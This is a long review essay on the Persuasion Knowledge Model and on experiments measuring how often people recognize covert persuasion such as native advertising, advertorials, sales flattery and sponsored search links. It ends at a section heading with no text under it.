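# Persuasion knowledge and whether audiences recognize covert persuasion

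## What persuasion knowledge is and what the model claims

Persuasion knowledge is what ordinary people believe about persuaders' motives and tactics, and about how to respond to them. The term comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, built a theory around it because, in their view, earlier theories had ignored this knowledge. Their typical cases were television commercials, advertising campaigns and conversations with salespeople. Researchers have since applied the concept to pricing, corporate social responsibility, digital celebrities and voice assistants, as Nielsen, Bellger and Siems recount in *The Washing Knowledge Model*.

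Persuasion knowledge helps people only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and much persuasion is presented in a way that makes it hard to notice. Suppose a reader opens a news site and finds a long feature on heat pumps, with a byline, photographs and an interview with a satisfied homeowner. A heat pump manufacturer paid for it, and a small line above the headline reads "partner content". She misses the line and finishes the piece believing that a reporter has looked into heat pumps and thinks well of them.

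The feature is native advertising, paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it. The small line is a sponsorship disclosure, a label or statement indicating that someone has paid for the content. Publishers word these labels inconsistently, and Ciurel observes that phrases such as "paid post" and "promoted by" avoid the term "advertising". Native advertising is one form of covert persuasion, which is any attempt to influence people in which someone hides or disguises the source or persuasive purpose. The reader is the target, the person someone is trying to persuade. The agent is whoever the target holds responsible for the attempt. The reader doesn't hold anyone responsible yet, because she doesn't see an attempt. If she later found out about the payment, she might blame the manufacturer, the newspaper or both.

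Recognition means classifying a message as advertising or another kind of persuasion attempt. Understanding of persuasive intent means grasping that someone designed the message to change one's attitude or behaviour. A person can do one without the other. Our reader might notice the label and conclude that a manufacturer had helped pay the newspaper's costs, much as a bank sponsors a concert, without suspecting that the manufacturer had influenced the article.

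Measuring how well an audience recognizes covert persuasion requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of people exposed to a persuasion attempt who recognize it. The false alarm rate is the share of people not exposed to an attempt who still report one. Suppose 100 people read the paid feature, another 100 read an ordinary news report about heat pumps, and a researcher asks all 200 whether they have just read an advertisement. If 40 readers of the paid feature and 30 readers of the ordinary report say yes, the hit rate is 40 per cent and the false alarm rate is 30 per cent. Only the difference between the rates, here 10 percentage points, is evidence that people can tell paid from unpaid content, because someone who called everything an advertisement would have a perfect hit rate without being able to distinguish the two.

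*Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which consumers who were more motivated to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion both where it existed and where it did not. Accuracy was associated with the ability to make sense of things, and motivation alone was not enough. Suspicion can therefore raise the rates of both correct detections and false alarms.

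### Target, agent, attempt and episode

Friestad and Wright studied persuasion from the target's perspective, whereas most earlier research had asked how persuaders could win compliance or design messages that change minds. Kirmani and Campbell (2009), in *Taking the Target's Perspective*, describe persuasion in this view as a game between buyer and seller, in which both have goals and the buyer has intuitive theories about how the game works.

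The target of a persuasion attempt draws on three bodies of knowledge. Topic knowledge consists of beliefs about the matter at hand, for example that a certain digital camera is out of date. Agent knowledge consists of beliefs about the persuader's traits, abilities and goals, and may be a stereotype (car salespeople are pushy) or a judgement about one person. Persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs about how persuasion works in general, including marketers' motives and tactics, how a tactic affects people's minds, whether it is effective and fair, and ways of responding. These beliefs can be fairly elaborate. Kirmani and Campbell cite a 1995 study by Friestad and Wright in which consumers thought that making people feel connected to an advertisement was harder than catching their attention, but mattered more for persuading them.

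The agent, such as a marketer, also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge. Instead of beliefs about the agent, the marketer has beliefs about the target, including what this customer wants, worries about and is likely to fall for.

The persuasion episode and the persuasion attempt are easy to confuse. Nielsen and colleagues describe the episode as the part of the agent's behaviour that the target can observe directly, such as a commercial or a remark across a counter. The attempt is the target's interpretation of the agent's efforts to influence her, and it may include several messages spread over time. The reader of the heat pump feature observed an episode, the article itself, but her own account of the morning includes no persuasion attempt.

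Friestad and Wright call whatever the target does in response "coping," though they did not intend the word to sound defensive. Targets have their own goals, such as buying a decent camera or leaving the shop by noon, and they cope by using what they know to keep control of the encounter and pursue those goals.

Kirmani and Campbell stress that the target's perception of a persuasion attempt is central to the theory, and that the theory is neutral about whether that perception is correct. A shopper who mistakes a kind word for a sales pitch uses persuasion knowledge just as much as one who recognizes a real pitch. This neutrality is sensible for psychologists who want to explain how people react, but it means that the model doesn't imply any hit rate or false alarm rate for recognizing covert persuasion. Both rates require comparing what the target perceived with what the agent was actually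 doing.

### A compliment at the sunglasses kiosk

A sunglasses sale shows how the parts of the model fit together. A shopper tries on a pair at a kiosk, and the clerk tells her that they suit her. The clerk knows the stock, has found that praise sells, and has judged that this customer cares how she looks. The shopper knows roughly what sunglasses ought to cost, which is topic knowledge. She believes that clerks at such kiosks earn commission, which is agent knowledge, and that sellers flatter people to close a sale, which is persuasion knowledge. The episode is the clerk's one friendly remark. From this remark and her beliefs, she may infer an attempt, in which he praised the glasses to sell them to her and perhaps joked about the weather for the same reason. She then copes with the attempt. She might discount the praise, ask a friend for a more honest opinion, or use the clerk's eagerness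 to have him fetch every other frame in her size.

Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested how 102 student shoppers responded to flattery from sales clerks, as Ray (2007) reports in *Suspicious minds*. Clerks at a sunglasses kiosk complimented some customers before they paid and others afterwards, and only chatted with a control group. Customers then reported in a questionnaire whether and when they had been flattered and how trustworthy they found the clerk. Flattery has an obvious motive before the sale, but much less of one once the customer has paid. Dahl told UBC News that participants distrusted the clerk's words even when the compliment clearly had no sales motive. The researchers call this the sinister attribution error, a readiness to see bad motives in behaviour that gives little reason to suspect them. Darke regards suspicion as the consumer's "default position".

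Distrust of a compliment after purchase is close to a false alarm, but there are two reasons it may not strictly be one. First, the clerk may have an ulterior motive, since flattering a paying customer could bring her back or keep her from returning the glasses. Second, the questionnaire measured how trustworthy the clerk seemed, rather than whether customers thought he was trying to persuade anyone. A customer can find a flatterer slightly insincere without thinking about what he wants.

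People also do not always look for motives. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that consumers draw on persuasion knowledge when they infer that a salesperson may be acting from a motive to persuade, and that this inference depends on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the consumer has to spare. For example, a shopper who is comparing prices while minding a child has little attention left to consider why the clerk is being friendly.

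### Change of meaning and how the knowledge grows

Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for the reinterpretation that occurs when a person comes to see a behaviour as a persuasion tactic. For example, a customer may take a compliment at face value until she realizes that sellers compliment customers in order to sell. The change can apply to a type of behaviour as well as to a single instance. Kirmani and Campbell describe a consumer who meets several salespeople in turn, each of whom happens to share her home town or hobby, and who eventually concludes that emphasizing similarity is a tactic. She then holds it against the next salesperson when he mentions a shared interest.

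Asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it if they think well of it, and less likely if they do not. Psychologists call this the mere-measurement effect. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, suspected that the effect depends on the question seeming innocent. They asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question. Others also saw a small tag naming a sponsor, either a professional body (the American Dental Association or the American Medical Association) or an invented trade group with an obvious stake in the answer (dental product manufacturers or fruit growers). A week later the students reported what they had done. Students who had not been asked about a behaviour served as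 its control group. In a pretest, 69 other people rated how much each version of the question seemed like an attempt to persuade them.

| | Not asked | Question alone | Professional body as sponsor | Trade group as sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasive intent (scale of 1 to 7) | – | 2.43 | 3.20 | 5.89 |
| Times flossed in the week | 6.41 | 10.00 | 8.30 | 1.75 |
| Times ate fatty food in the week | 4.33 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 3.74 |

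Without a named sponsor, the question raised flossing by more than half and cut fatty food consumption by more than half. When the same question carried a trade group's name, it no longer produced a statistically significant reduction in fatty food consumption, and students reported far less flossing than those who were not asked. Williams and colleagues read the flossing result as a backlash. This reading calls for some caution because students who resented the trade group may have reported less flossing without actually flossing less, and 27 of the original 232 participants were missing from the follow-up. But the same researchers found the pattern again in a further experiment on product choice and consumption. They also found that people could correct for the question's influence only when they had mental capacity to spare. Teaching people that such questions are persuasive weakened the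 effect, which is a change of meaning produced by instruction.

In the flossing experiment, however, students could tell from the sponsor's name that someone had an interest in whether they flossed. Covert persuasion is harder to recognize when the question names no sponsor. That version had the strongest influence, and people saw the least persuasive intent in it.

According to Friestad and Wright, people acquire persuasion knowledge throughout their lives. They learn from their own dealings with persuaders, from talking with family and friends about who was trying to get what from whom, and from their culture's commentary on advertising and selling. Kirmani and Campbell write that young children tend to take actions at face value and that people begin to consider underlying motives at about age 11. Adults keep learning, sometimes just from reading an article that describes a practice as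 a sales tactic.

Such learning has limits. Kirmani and Campbell cite work by Brad Sagarin and others showing that people consider themselves harder to persuade than their peers, so someone who learns that a tactic works on others may see no reason to guard against it. They also leave open whether a lesson learned in one setting carries over to another. Someone who has learned to distrust a salesman's professed love of sailing may not think of it when an advertisement uses the same device. If lessons don't carry over, audiences have to learn largely anew how to recognize persuasion in each new format.

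It matters which kind of persuasion knowledge a researcher has measured, for the same reason. Nielsen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Chang-Dae Ham and others, separate dispositional persuasion knowledge, a person's general understanding of tactics, from situational persuasion knowledge, the activation of that understanding by a particular message. Researchers have no standard measure of either. A well-known dispositional scale asks people to agree or disagree with statements such as "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy". The reader of the heat pump feature might sincerely agree with that statement on the same morning the feature deceived her.

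### Whether persuasion knowledge means scepticism

Many researchers have treated persuasion knowledge as nearly the same thing as scepticism, so that the more people know about persuasion, the less they believe persuaders. A fair amount of evidence points that way. In Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi's meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), most results link persuasion knowledge to more coping and to less favourable evaluations of what marketers do, though results vary considerably between studies.

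The variation is less surprising given what "coping" meant in the 1994 model. Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 strategies that consumers use with sellers and sorted them under two roles. As "persuasion sentries", consumers guard against unwanted influence by forestalling, deceiving or confronting the seller, walking away, reading up on cars before visiting the dealer, or bringing along a friend who haggles better. As "persuasion seekers", they know they are dealing with a persuader and have decided that he can be useful to them, so they ask for help, test whether he knows anything about computers, steer him towards what they need, and accept his assistance.

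Consumers' knowledge of how marketing works can even help the marketer. In research that Kirmani and Campbell review, consumers took an expensive campaign or a generous warranty as a sign that the product was good, reasoning that a firm would not go to such trouble over a bad one. Past a certain point, however, heavy spending made them suspect that something was wrong with the product. In both cases, they were reasoning from beliefs about sellers' motives.

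"Beyond Skepticism", by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson, reports experiments testing whether persuasion knowledge amounts to scepticism, which Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes. Isaac and Grayson first asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics. Some rated each tactic on 12 traits, half positive and half negative, and others chose which of 12 words best fitted a tactic. Consumers trusted quite a few of the tactics. Promises to match a competitor's price and to give full refunds were among the most trusted, while "limited time" offers and comparisons of the product to something unrelated, such as a jewel, were among the least trusted.

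Isaac and Grayson then showed people an advertisement for headphones. They asked one group to consider why a company might have chosen that approach, and a control group to think about what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted favourable reviews from industry experts, people who had thought about the tactic judged the advertisement more favourably than people who had thought about headphones. When it used testimonials from paid actors, thinking about the tactic did not make people judge it more favourably. So prompting people to use their persuasion knowledge made the advertisement more credible when the tactic was one that people consider honest.

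Part of the reason so many earlier studies found scepticism may be how researchers prompted persuasion knowledge. Isaac and Grayson (2020), in *Priming Skepticism*, point out that experimenters have often used materials that emphasise manipulation. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones, which mentioned both good and bad motives behind persuasive messages, and found that the two can affect scepticism differently. These experiments alone can't establish how much of the scepticism in earlier studies came from the prompts, because they did not reanalyse those studies.

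The headphone result is not evidence about covert persuasion, because everyone in that experiment knew they were looking at an advertisement. A sponsor who disguises an advertisement as journalism is more like the company with the paid actors than the one quoting expert reviews, because the disguise is itself a tactic, and people are likely to resent it when they discover it.

Recognition may also fail to protect people who do turn sceptical. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied compliments from a store to its customers. According to AMA's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, a digest from the American Marketing Association, the compliments had a positive effect even when recipients were aware of the insincerity or the ulterior motive. The university's own account, HKUST (2010), reports that explicit attitudes, the opinions people state on reflection,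 suffered, while implicit attitudes, automatic evaluations made without reasoning, stayed favourable. Together with the sunglasses study, this suggests that people can distrust a flatterer and still warm to the shop. Participants who had first written about a good trait of their own were not susceptible in this way, perhaps because they had less need of the store's praise.

### Before the target notices anything

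In the model, people use persuasion knowledge to decide whether something is a persuasion attempt and to respond if it is. Kirmani and Campbell describe the first step as comparing what one notices with what one has stored in memory. Friestad and Wright worked out the response in some detail but said less about how people identify an attempt. This hardly mattered for television commercials and car salesmen, because their intent to persuade is obvious.

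Later research has mostly studied the same kinds of situations. Kirmani and Campbell list features that lead people to infer an ulterior motive, including flattery, rhetorical questions, expensive default options and puppies in advertisements for unrelated products. In most of these cases the target already knows that she is watching an advertisement or dealing with a seller, but she may not notice the particular tactic. How people come to see an action as a tactic at all was still unsettled in 2009, when Kirmani and Campbell named it as a promising subject for research.

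The difficulty is clear when a message is disguised. The heat pump feature was designed to look like a newspaper article, so it closely matches the reader's idea of one, and even a thorough knowledge of commercials would not help her recognize it as advertising. It would help her to know that newspapers sell space for such features and call them "partner content". Isaac and Calder (2023) argue in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* that, with branded content now embedded in news and entertainment, the model has to include what consumers know about marketing through media and the situational cues that activate this knowledge. Other researchers have built separate accounts of the recognition step, such as the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects model, which is listed in Grady College's *covert advertising Archive*.

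Two years later, the same pair reviewed the whole field in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025). They credit it with investigating effects that apply to traditional media advertising, but find that theory has not kept up, with researchers much better able to show that persuasion knowledge changes people's reactions than to explain why. They suggest looking to dual-process theories, which separate quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. This fits the evidence on flattery, where people's automatic and deliberate reactions seem to differ.

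Nielsen and colleagues point out that in the 1994 article, recognition of persuasive intent is a necessary condition for everything that follows. They credit Isaac and Calder with being the first to work out how the model might apply without it. Under this proposal, people may respond to a hidden message through implicit associations or broad beliefs about how the media operate, without ever consciously identifying the attempt. For instance, a reader who believes that newspapers run many paid features might trust every feature a little less. This remains a conjecture, and it would be hard to test by asking people whether they had seen an advertisement, since they would truthfully answer no. It would also protect readers poorly, because a reader who cannot tell paid features from unpaid ones has to discount the honest reporting too.

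## How often readers recognize native advertising

In a much-cited experiment, 9 per cent of American adults who read a bank's paid article on a news site recognized it as advertising. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) still gives 9 per cent as the share of people who identify advertorials, which are advertisements written to look like editorial articles. In other studies, researchers have reported rates as high as 80 per cent. The researchers studied different formats and audiences, and they also asked very different questions.

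### How researchers measure recognition

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the reader of the heat pump feature recognized it as advertising. If he asks her whether the article was an advertisement, the question suggests the idea to her. She thinks back to the homeowner, decides he sounded too satisfied, and says yes, so the researcher records recognition that his question produced. If he never mentions advertising, she may not bring it up even if she noticed the label.

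Researchers who study native advertising on news sites usually combine a yes-or-no question with open questions. They first ask whether there was any advertising on the page. Someone who says yes may be thinking of a banner ad, so the researchers then ask where the advertising was and why the person thought it was advertising. Coders count only the people whose answers point to the article itself. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) used this method in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, as had several earlier studies.

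This method tends to undercount. People who say no to the opening question never reach the other two, even if they realized a company had paid for the article. Others skip the explanation or give one too vague to code. The method can also overcount, since a question about advertising makes people think back over the page, and a few may realize only then that it was an ad.

A rating scale asks people to what degree what they saw was advertising. It picks up both people who noticed the advertising but would not have mentioned it unprompted and people who had not thought of it until they read the question. Researchers often report the result as an average. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, the mean recognition score was 3.55 among children who saw no disclosure and 5.13 among those who saw one and remembered it. Such averages are good for comparing groups, but researchers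 cannot convert them into the share of people who recognized the advertising without choosing a score that counts as recognition.

When researchers ask a yes-or-no question, they can report the share of people who recognize advertising, and that share is often high. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, which covers 3,149 adolescents, 65 per cent recognized advertising on social media with no disclosure, 69 per cent with a partial disclosure and 80 per cent with a full one. Full disclosure clearly helped, but the study had no group that looked at unpaid posts, so it could not measure a false alarm rate.

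In thought-listing, people write down what was going through their minds immediately after reading, before any question about advertising can suggest the answer. A reader who writes "this is just an ad for heat pumps" has recognized it. But people write down whatever was foremost in their minds, so a reader who noticed the label and then got interested in her boiler may write only about the boiler and be missed by a researcher who counts only these spontaneous remarks.

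Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, gave German internet users screenshots of Google results and asked them to mark either the advertisements or the unpaid "organic" results. The task reveals both missed advertisements and organic results mistaken for advertisements. However, it measures how well people can recognize advertisements when told to look for them, which they do not normally do when searching for information.

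In *Blurred Lines*, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, tested real search and native advertisements against versions with improved labels. They avoided asking participants directly whether an item was an advertisement. An advantage of this comparison is that a participant's general suspicion of everything online should affect both versions about equally.

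In *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky surveyed nearly 600 consumers about an advertorial on a blog, and 27 per cent thought a reporter or editor had written it. The other 73 per cent did not necessarily recognize it as an advertisement, since a person can doubt that a reporter wrote something without knowing who did. Still, fewer people may wrongly believe that a reporter or editor wrote an advertorial than fail to call it "advertising".

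### The Bank of America experiment

Amazeen and Wojdynski ran their experiment in January and February 2017 through the polling firm YouGov, with 800 people chosen to represent US adults. Everyone read the same 515-word article about mobile banking. The article, produced by a content marketing agency and sponsored by Bank of America, had already appeared as a native advertisement on a newspaper's website. The researchers placed it in a page from either Vox, which publishes only online, or a newspaper. In the newspaper groups, liberals saw *The New York Times* and conservatives saw *The Wall Street Journal*, so that hostility to a paper's politics would not affect their answers.

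Most participants saw the article with a label identifying it as paid content. The researchers varied the type of publisher (online-only or established newspaper), the wording of the label (three versions), its visual prominence (low or high) and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. They used every combination of these features, which made 24 pages. This factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of one feature while averaging over the others. Two more pages carried the article with a reporter's byline, no label, and an ordinary display advertisement in the middle. The researchers assigned participants to pages at random.

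After reading, participants listed their thoughts, did an unrelated task and then answered questions, including whether there had been any advertising on the page. Of the whole sample, 48 per cent said there had. Two research assistants coded participants' explanations under fairly generous rules, counting anyone who said that the article or the whole page was or seemed like advertising, even if they said only that it was basically promoting the bank. The coders' agreement was good, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the people who had read a labelled version, 9 per cent recognized the article as advertising.

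The 48 per cent figure includes about 60 people whose page had a display advertisement. Even if all of them said yes, at least 43 per cent of the people who read the labelled article must have said yes too. Only 9 per cent recognized the article as advertising, so at least about a third of those readers believed there was advertising somewhere on the page but did not connect it with the article. Their pages had an ordinary photograph where the other pages had a display advertisement. Some of them may have mistaken the label for a small, separate advertisement. Wojdynski had found in an earlier experiment that adding a sponsor's logo makes this mistake more likely.

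| Feature of the label | Version | Share who recognized the article as advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Small, light grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red box | 11.0% |
| Bank's logo beside the label | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The differences for wording and prominence were statistically significant, while the difference for the logo fell just short of significance. The heat pump feature carried the words "partner content", and in this experiment only about eight of the nearly 250 people who saw that wording recognized the article as advertising. The words "paid advertisement" worked better, but only 12 per cent of the people who saw them recognized the article as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that many of the labels they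 tested were more noticeable than advertisers would want.

Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognize the advertisement. Amazeen and Wojdynski report this as odds, the number of people who recognized the article as advertising divided by the number who did not. With the label and other characteristics held constant, each additional year of age multiplied the odds by 0.97, and each additional year of education multiplied them by 1.32. A reader 30 years older therefore had roughly 40 per cent of a younger reader's odds, and four more years of education about tripled them. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that younger people have had more practice sorting online content because they get more of their news online, which fits the idea that people build up persuasion knowledge through experience.

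The 9 per cent hit rate among people who saw the "partner content" label can be compared with a rough false alarm rate from the same experiment. Two of the people whose version carried a reporter's byline, about 3 per cent of that group, said the whole article was advertising. The researchers dropped them from the analysis.

The byline group had only about 60 people, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. Those readers also saw a display advertisement, which gave them an obvious answer when they were asked where they had seen advertising and may have kept them from mentioning the article. The text was originally an advertisement for Bank of America, so the two people who raised a false alarm were right about where it came from. Amazeen found a much clearer difference in a 2021 study, with 20 per cent recognition compared with 2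 per cent among controls.

In 2019 Amazeen and Wojdynski published a second paper, with 738 participants and again a recognition rate of fewer than one in ten. They explain in a note that the data come from the 24 conditions of the larger experiment that used labelled pages, so the second paper is not a replication, and the two provide a single estimate. The second paper also found that people who follow the news to inform themselves were more likely to recognize the advertisement, and that those who recognized it mentally argued against the article more.

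In the 2018 paper, readers who recognized the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. But they felt warmer towards journalism in general, at 60 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" compared with 51. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot imitation journalism may value real journalism more. The experiment assigned labels at random, but not recognition, so some of these differences may have existed before anyone read the article. Younger and better-educated people, for example, may think differently about news publishers.

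### Other experiments with paid articles

Studies commonly find that few readers recognize native advertising. Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans reported recognition rates of 7 and 17 per cent. In a later online survey of 443 people, Amazeen and Ashley Muddiman found that fewer than one in five recognized native advertisements labelled "sponsored content", Amazeen told Inter-Media. She summarized the academic research in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* and put the typical figure at fewer than one in four.

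These results are not fully independent, because a handful of researchers, often working together, produced most of them and favour the same measure. For example, Amazeen and Bucy also used one closed question and two open ones in a 2019 study of 770 people, according to the review *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*. If this measure misses some readers who recognize native advertising, every study that uses it will have the same error.

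Other groups have also found widespread confusion. According to The Nation, about two-thirds of people in a 2016 Georgetown University study mistook advertorials for real content, and 80 per cent of students in a Stanford University study from the same year took native advertisements for news stories. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at most about a third of people recognized the advertising in the first study and at most a fifth in the second. Both limits are higher than 9 per cent.

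*The “Future of Energy”?* (Amazeen, Sovacool and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that tested 1,045 US participants with an ExxonMobil native advertisement about the company's green energy projects. The in-house advertising studio of *The New York Times* created the advertisement, and the newspaper's website published it in 2018. Some participants saw social media posts featuring the advertisement with a disclosure, and others saw them without one. Boston University reports that the disclosure more than doubled the likelihood that a participant recognized the content as advertising. But Amazeen says in the university's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions* that most people had trouble telling native advertisements from genuine news even with the disclosures.

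### Whether recognition has improved

No one seems to have shown the same native article to comparable samples year after year, so the experiments can't establish a trend. Differences between recognition rates of 7, 9 and 20 per cent could easily come from the articles, the labels or the participants. The best evidence on change over time comes from search engines, where the disguised advertisement is a paid link that resembles the unpaid links below it.

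Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, shows search engine users a screenshot of Google results for "walking boots" and asks why the top four links, which carry the word "sponsored", appear where they do. The correct answer is that they appear there only because companies paid for the position. According to Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), 48 per cent answered correctly in 2018, when the regulator first asked the question in this form. The figure was 54 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024.

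The figure was 52 per cent in the next round, according to Price (2026) in *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*. Ofcom changed its methods for that round, which it carried out in autumn 2025, and warns in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that trends involving that year are only indicative. A change of a few points is therefore not evidence of progress. Answers to a related question seem to have got worse. The share of search engine users who thought that a website's appearance in the results meant it was accurate and unbiased rose from 20 per cent in 2018 to 27 per cent in 2024.

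Ofcom's test is also easier than recognizing an ad on a news site, because the question directs people to the links and the picture includes the label, whereas news readers have to notice an ad unprompted. People can also guess. In 2024, 25 per cent said the top links were the most popular results and 24 per cent said they were the most relevant. If everyone who gave a wrong answer was guessing at random among three options, about another quarter of users would have guessed correctly, leaving only about a quarter who knew the answer. This assumption is pessimistic, because some people may sincerely believe that Google puts the best results first, but the possibility of guessing makes the 51 per cent who answered correctly closer to an upper limit than to a cautious estimate.

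Recognition rates also depend on how answers are scored. In an earlier round of Ofcom's research, which ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results* describes, 1,328 people could choose more than one explanation for the top results. Sixty per cent said the links were paid, but only 49 per cent chose that answer alone. The other 11 per cent thought the links were paid and were also the best or most popular results, so a strict standard would not count them as recognizing the advertising. Ofcom scores answers about search results more strictly than answers about a paid Instagram post by the footballer David Beckham, for which it accepts that payment was at least part of the reason. In 2024, 76 per cent gave an answer that met this looser standard.

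In 2024, 59 per cent of British search engine users over 65 identified the sponsored links correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. In the Bank of America experiment, which used American news pages, younger readers did better. The countries, years and measures all differ, but the reversal suggests that neither age group is better at spotting advertisements in general. People may instead learn to recognize each format separately.

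People's confidence is a poor guide to their ability to recognize advertising. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, 82 per cent of online adults felt confident that they could recognize advertising online, and about four in ten search engine users were confident but wrong about the sponsored links. Lewandowski and colleagues found much the same in a market research firm's December 2013 survey of 1,000 internet users in Germany. Of these users, 91 per cent gave their own search skills one of the top two grades on a six-grade scale, and 81 per cent knew that Google makes money from advertising, yet only a small percentage could reliably distinguish advertisements from organic results. Their knowledge about the agent did little to help them pick out the advertisements on a page.

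There is little reason to expect readers to recognize the paid content now on news sites any better. Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected 186,000 advertising links over five months from 450 news sites around the world. They found that about one site in three, including well-known outlets such as *The Guardian* and CNN, carried advertisements leading to advertorials with deceptive features. The advertorials' operators often used small type, colour and placement to obscure the legal disclosure, and tended to write it in more sophisticated language than the surrounding text.

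Readers reached the advertorials in that study by clicking an advertisement that took them to an outside website, whereas the Bank of America article was on the publisher's own page. Papadogiannakis and colleagues did not test whether readers recognized the advertorials, either. But experiments that show a label in large type on a red box probably overstate how often readers recognize advertising that is deliberately disguised.

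### Whether the measures undercount

Amazeen and Wojdynski raise the main objection to their 9 per cent figure. Some participants may have taken the question about advertising to mean display advertising and answered no, even though they understood that a sponsor had paid for the article and influenced it. The word "sponsored" makes this more likely, because many people do not realize that it means paid advertising. Such readers did not classify the article as an advertisement, but it would be misleading to say they were fooled in the same way as someone who took it for a reporter's work.

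Some participants may well also have noticed the label in passing but forgotten it by the time they were asked about advertising, which was after other tasks. By then, many had forgotten much more basic facts about what they had read. Given five news organizations to choose from, only 27 per cent of those who had seen the Vox page could identify Vox as the publisher, and about 40 per cent of those who had seen a newspaper's page could identify the newspaper.

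Coding mistakes can't have caused a large undercount of recognition. The assistants who coded the 800 responses found only 18 ambiguous, and Amazeen and Wojdynski say they counted those as recognition. Any large undercount would have to come from people who said they saw no advertising, or who said they saw some but pointed to something other than the native ad. On the other hand, recognition could be lower in everyday life than in the experiment, because people who have agreed to read an article and answer questions about it probably read it more attentively than they normally would.

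Amazeen and Wojdynski describe an experiment by Sunny Jung Kim and Jeffrey Hancock as having found that advertorials made people think of persuasion without making them think of advertising. If that is right, the objection is stronger, because a question about advertising would miss readers who sensed that someone was trying to persuade them but did not think of it as advertising.

*How Advertorials Deactivate Advertising Schema* (Hancock and Kim, 2017) reports two experiments on advertisements for health products. An advertising schema is the set of expectations people have when they realize they are looking at an advertisement, including that it is trying to persuade them. In the first experiment, with 337 people, advertorials were less likely than traditional advertisements to bring this schema to mind, and awareness of persuasive intent fell the most. According to Dartmouth (2016), the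 university where Kim worked, this awareness fell especially sharply when the advertorial had no "advertisement" label. In the second experiment, with 336 people, readers were less sceptical when useful health information came before the product.

These comparisons show that advertorials brought persuasion to mind less often than ordinary advertisements did, but not how many readers still thought of it. Amazeen and Wojdynski's 9 per cent is best understood as the share of readers who, when asked about advertising on the page, identified the article as an example of it. The share who felt at least some suspicion is probably higher, but it is unlikely that most of the others understood what the bank was doing. If they had, awareness of persuasive intent should not have fallen when recognition of advertising did, and Hancock and Kim found that it fell too.

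## What makes people recognize a persuasion attempt

Most readers don't recognize native advertisements, but some do. The reader of the heat pump feature might have recognized it as an advertisement if she had seen the words "partner content" and known what they meant, or if she had wondered why the satisfied homeowner kept naming the manufacturer. Her chances would also have depended on how closely she was reading and whether anything had already made her wary.

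### Two routes to recognition

Wojdynski and Evans developed the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects (CARE) model after reviewing experiments on sponsored articles, other native formats and product placement. They concluded that how people respond to such messages depends largely on whether they recognize them as advertising. *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (Amazeen, 2021) points out that older theories of persuasion, including the Persuasion Knowledge Model, take this recognition for granted.

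The CARE model describes two routes to recognition. On the top-down route, the reader learns from a disclosure that the content is advertising. She has to notice the label and understand it, and its wording and position affect how many readers do both. On the bottom-up route, she infers that the content is advertising from the message or its surroundings. Clues might include a brand name that keeps recurring in an article, a feature on heat pumps in the middle of the celebrity news, or a discount code in a social media post.

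Either route activates the reader's advertising schema. She built this schema from past experience, so someone who has never seen a paid feature may have no suitable category for it. The schema is fairly stable, but two other influences in the model, ability and motivation, change with the situation. Ability is how well she can process the content at that moment, and a small screen or a noisy train can reduce it. Motivation is how much the content matters to her. Someone about to replace her boiler may read the feature closely enough to ask who produced it and why. In the model, a reader needs some ability and some motivation to recognize an advertisement.

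*Effects of Disclosure, Placement Type and Ad-Context Congruence* reports an online experiment in which a disclosure directly increased recognition of the persuasion attempt. Mentioning the brand in the text increased it indirectly, by helping people recognize the brand, and this effect varied with how well the advertisement fitted its surroundings.

### Motivation, ability and small screens

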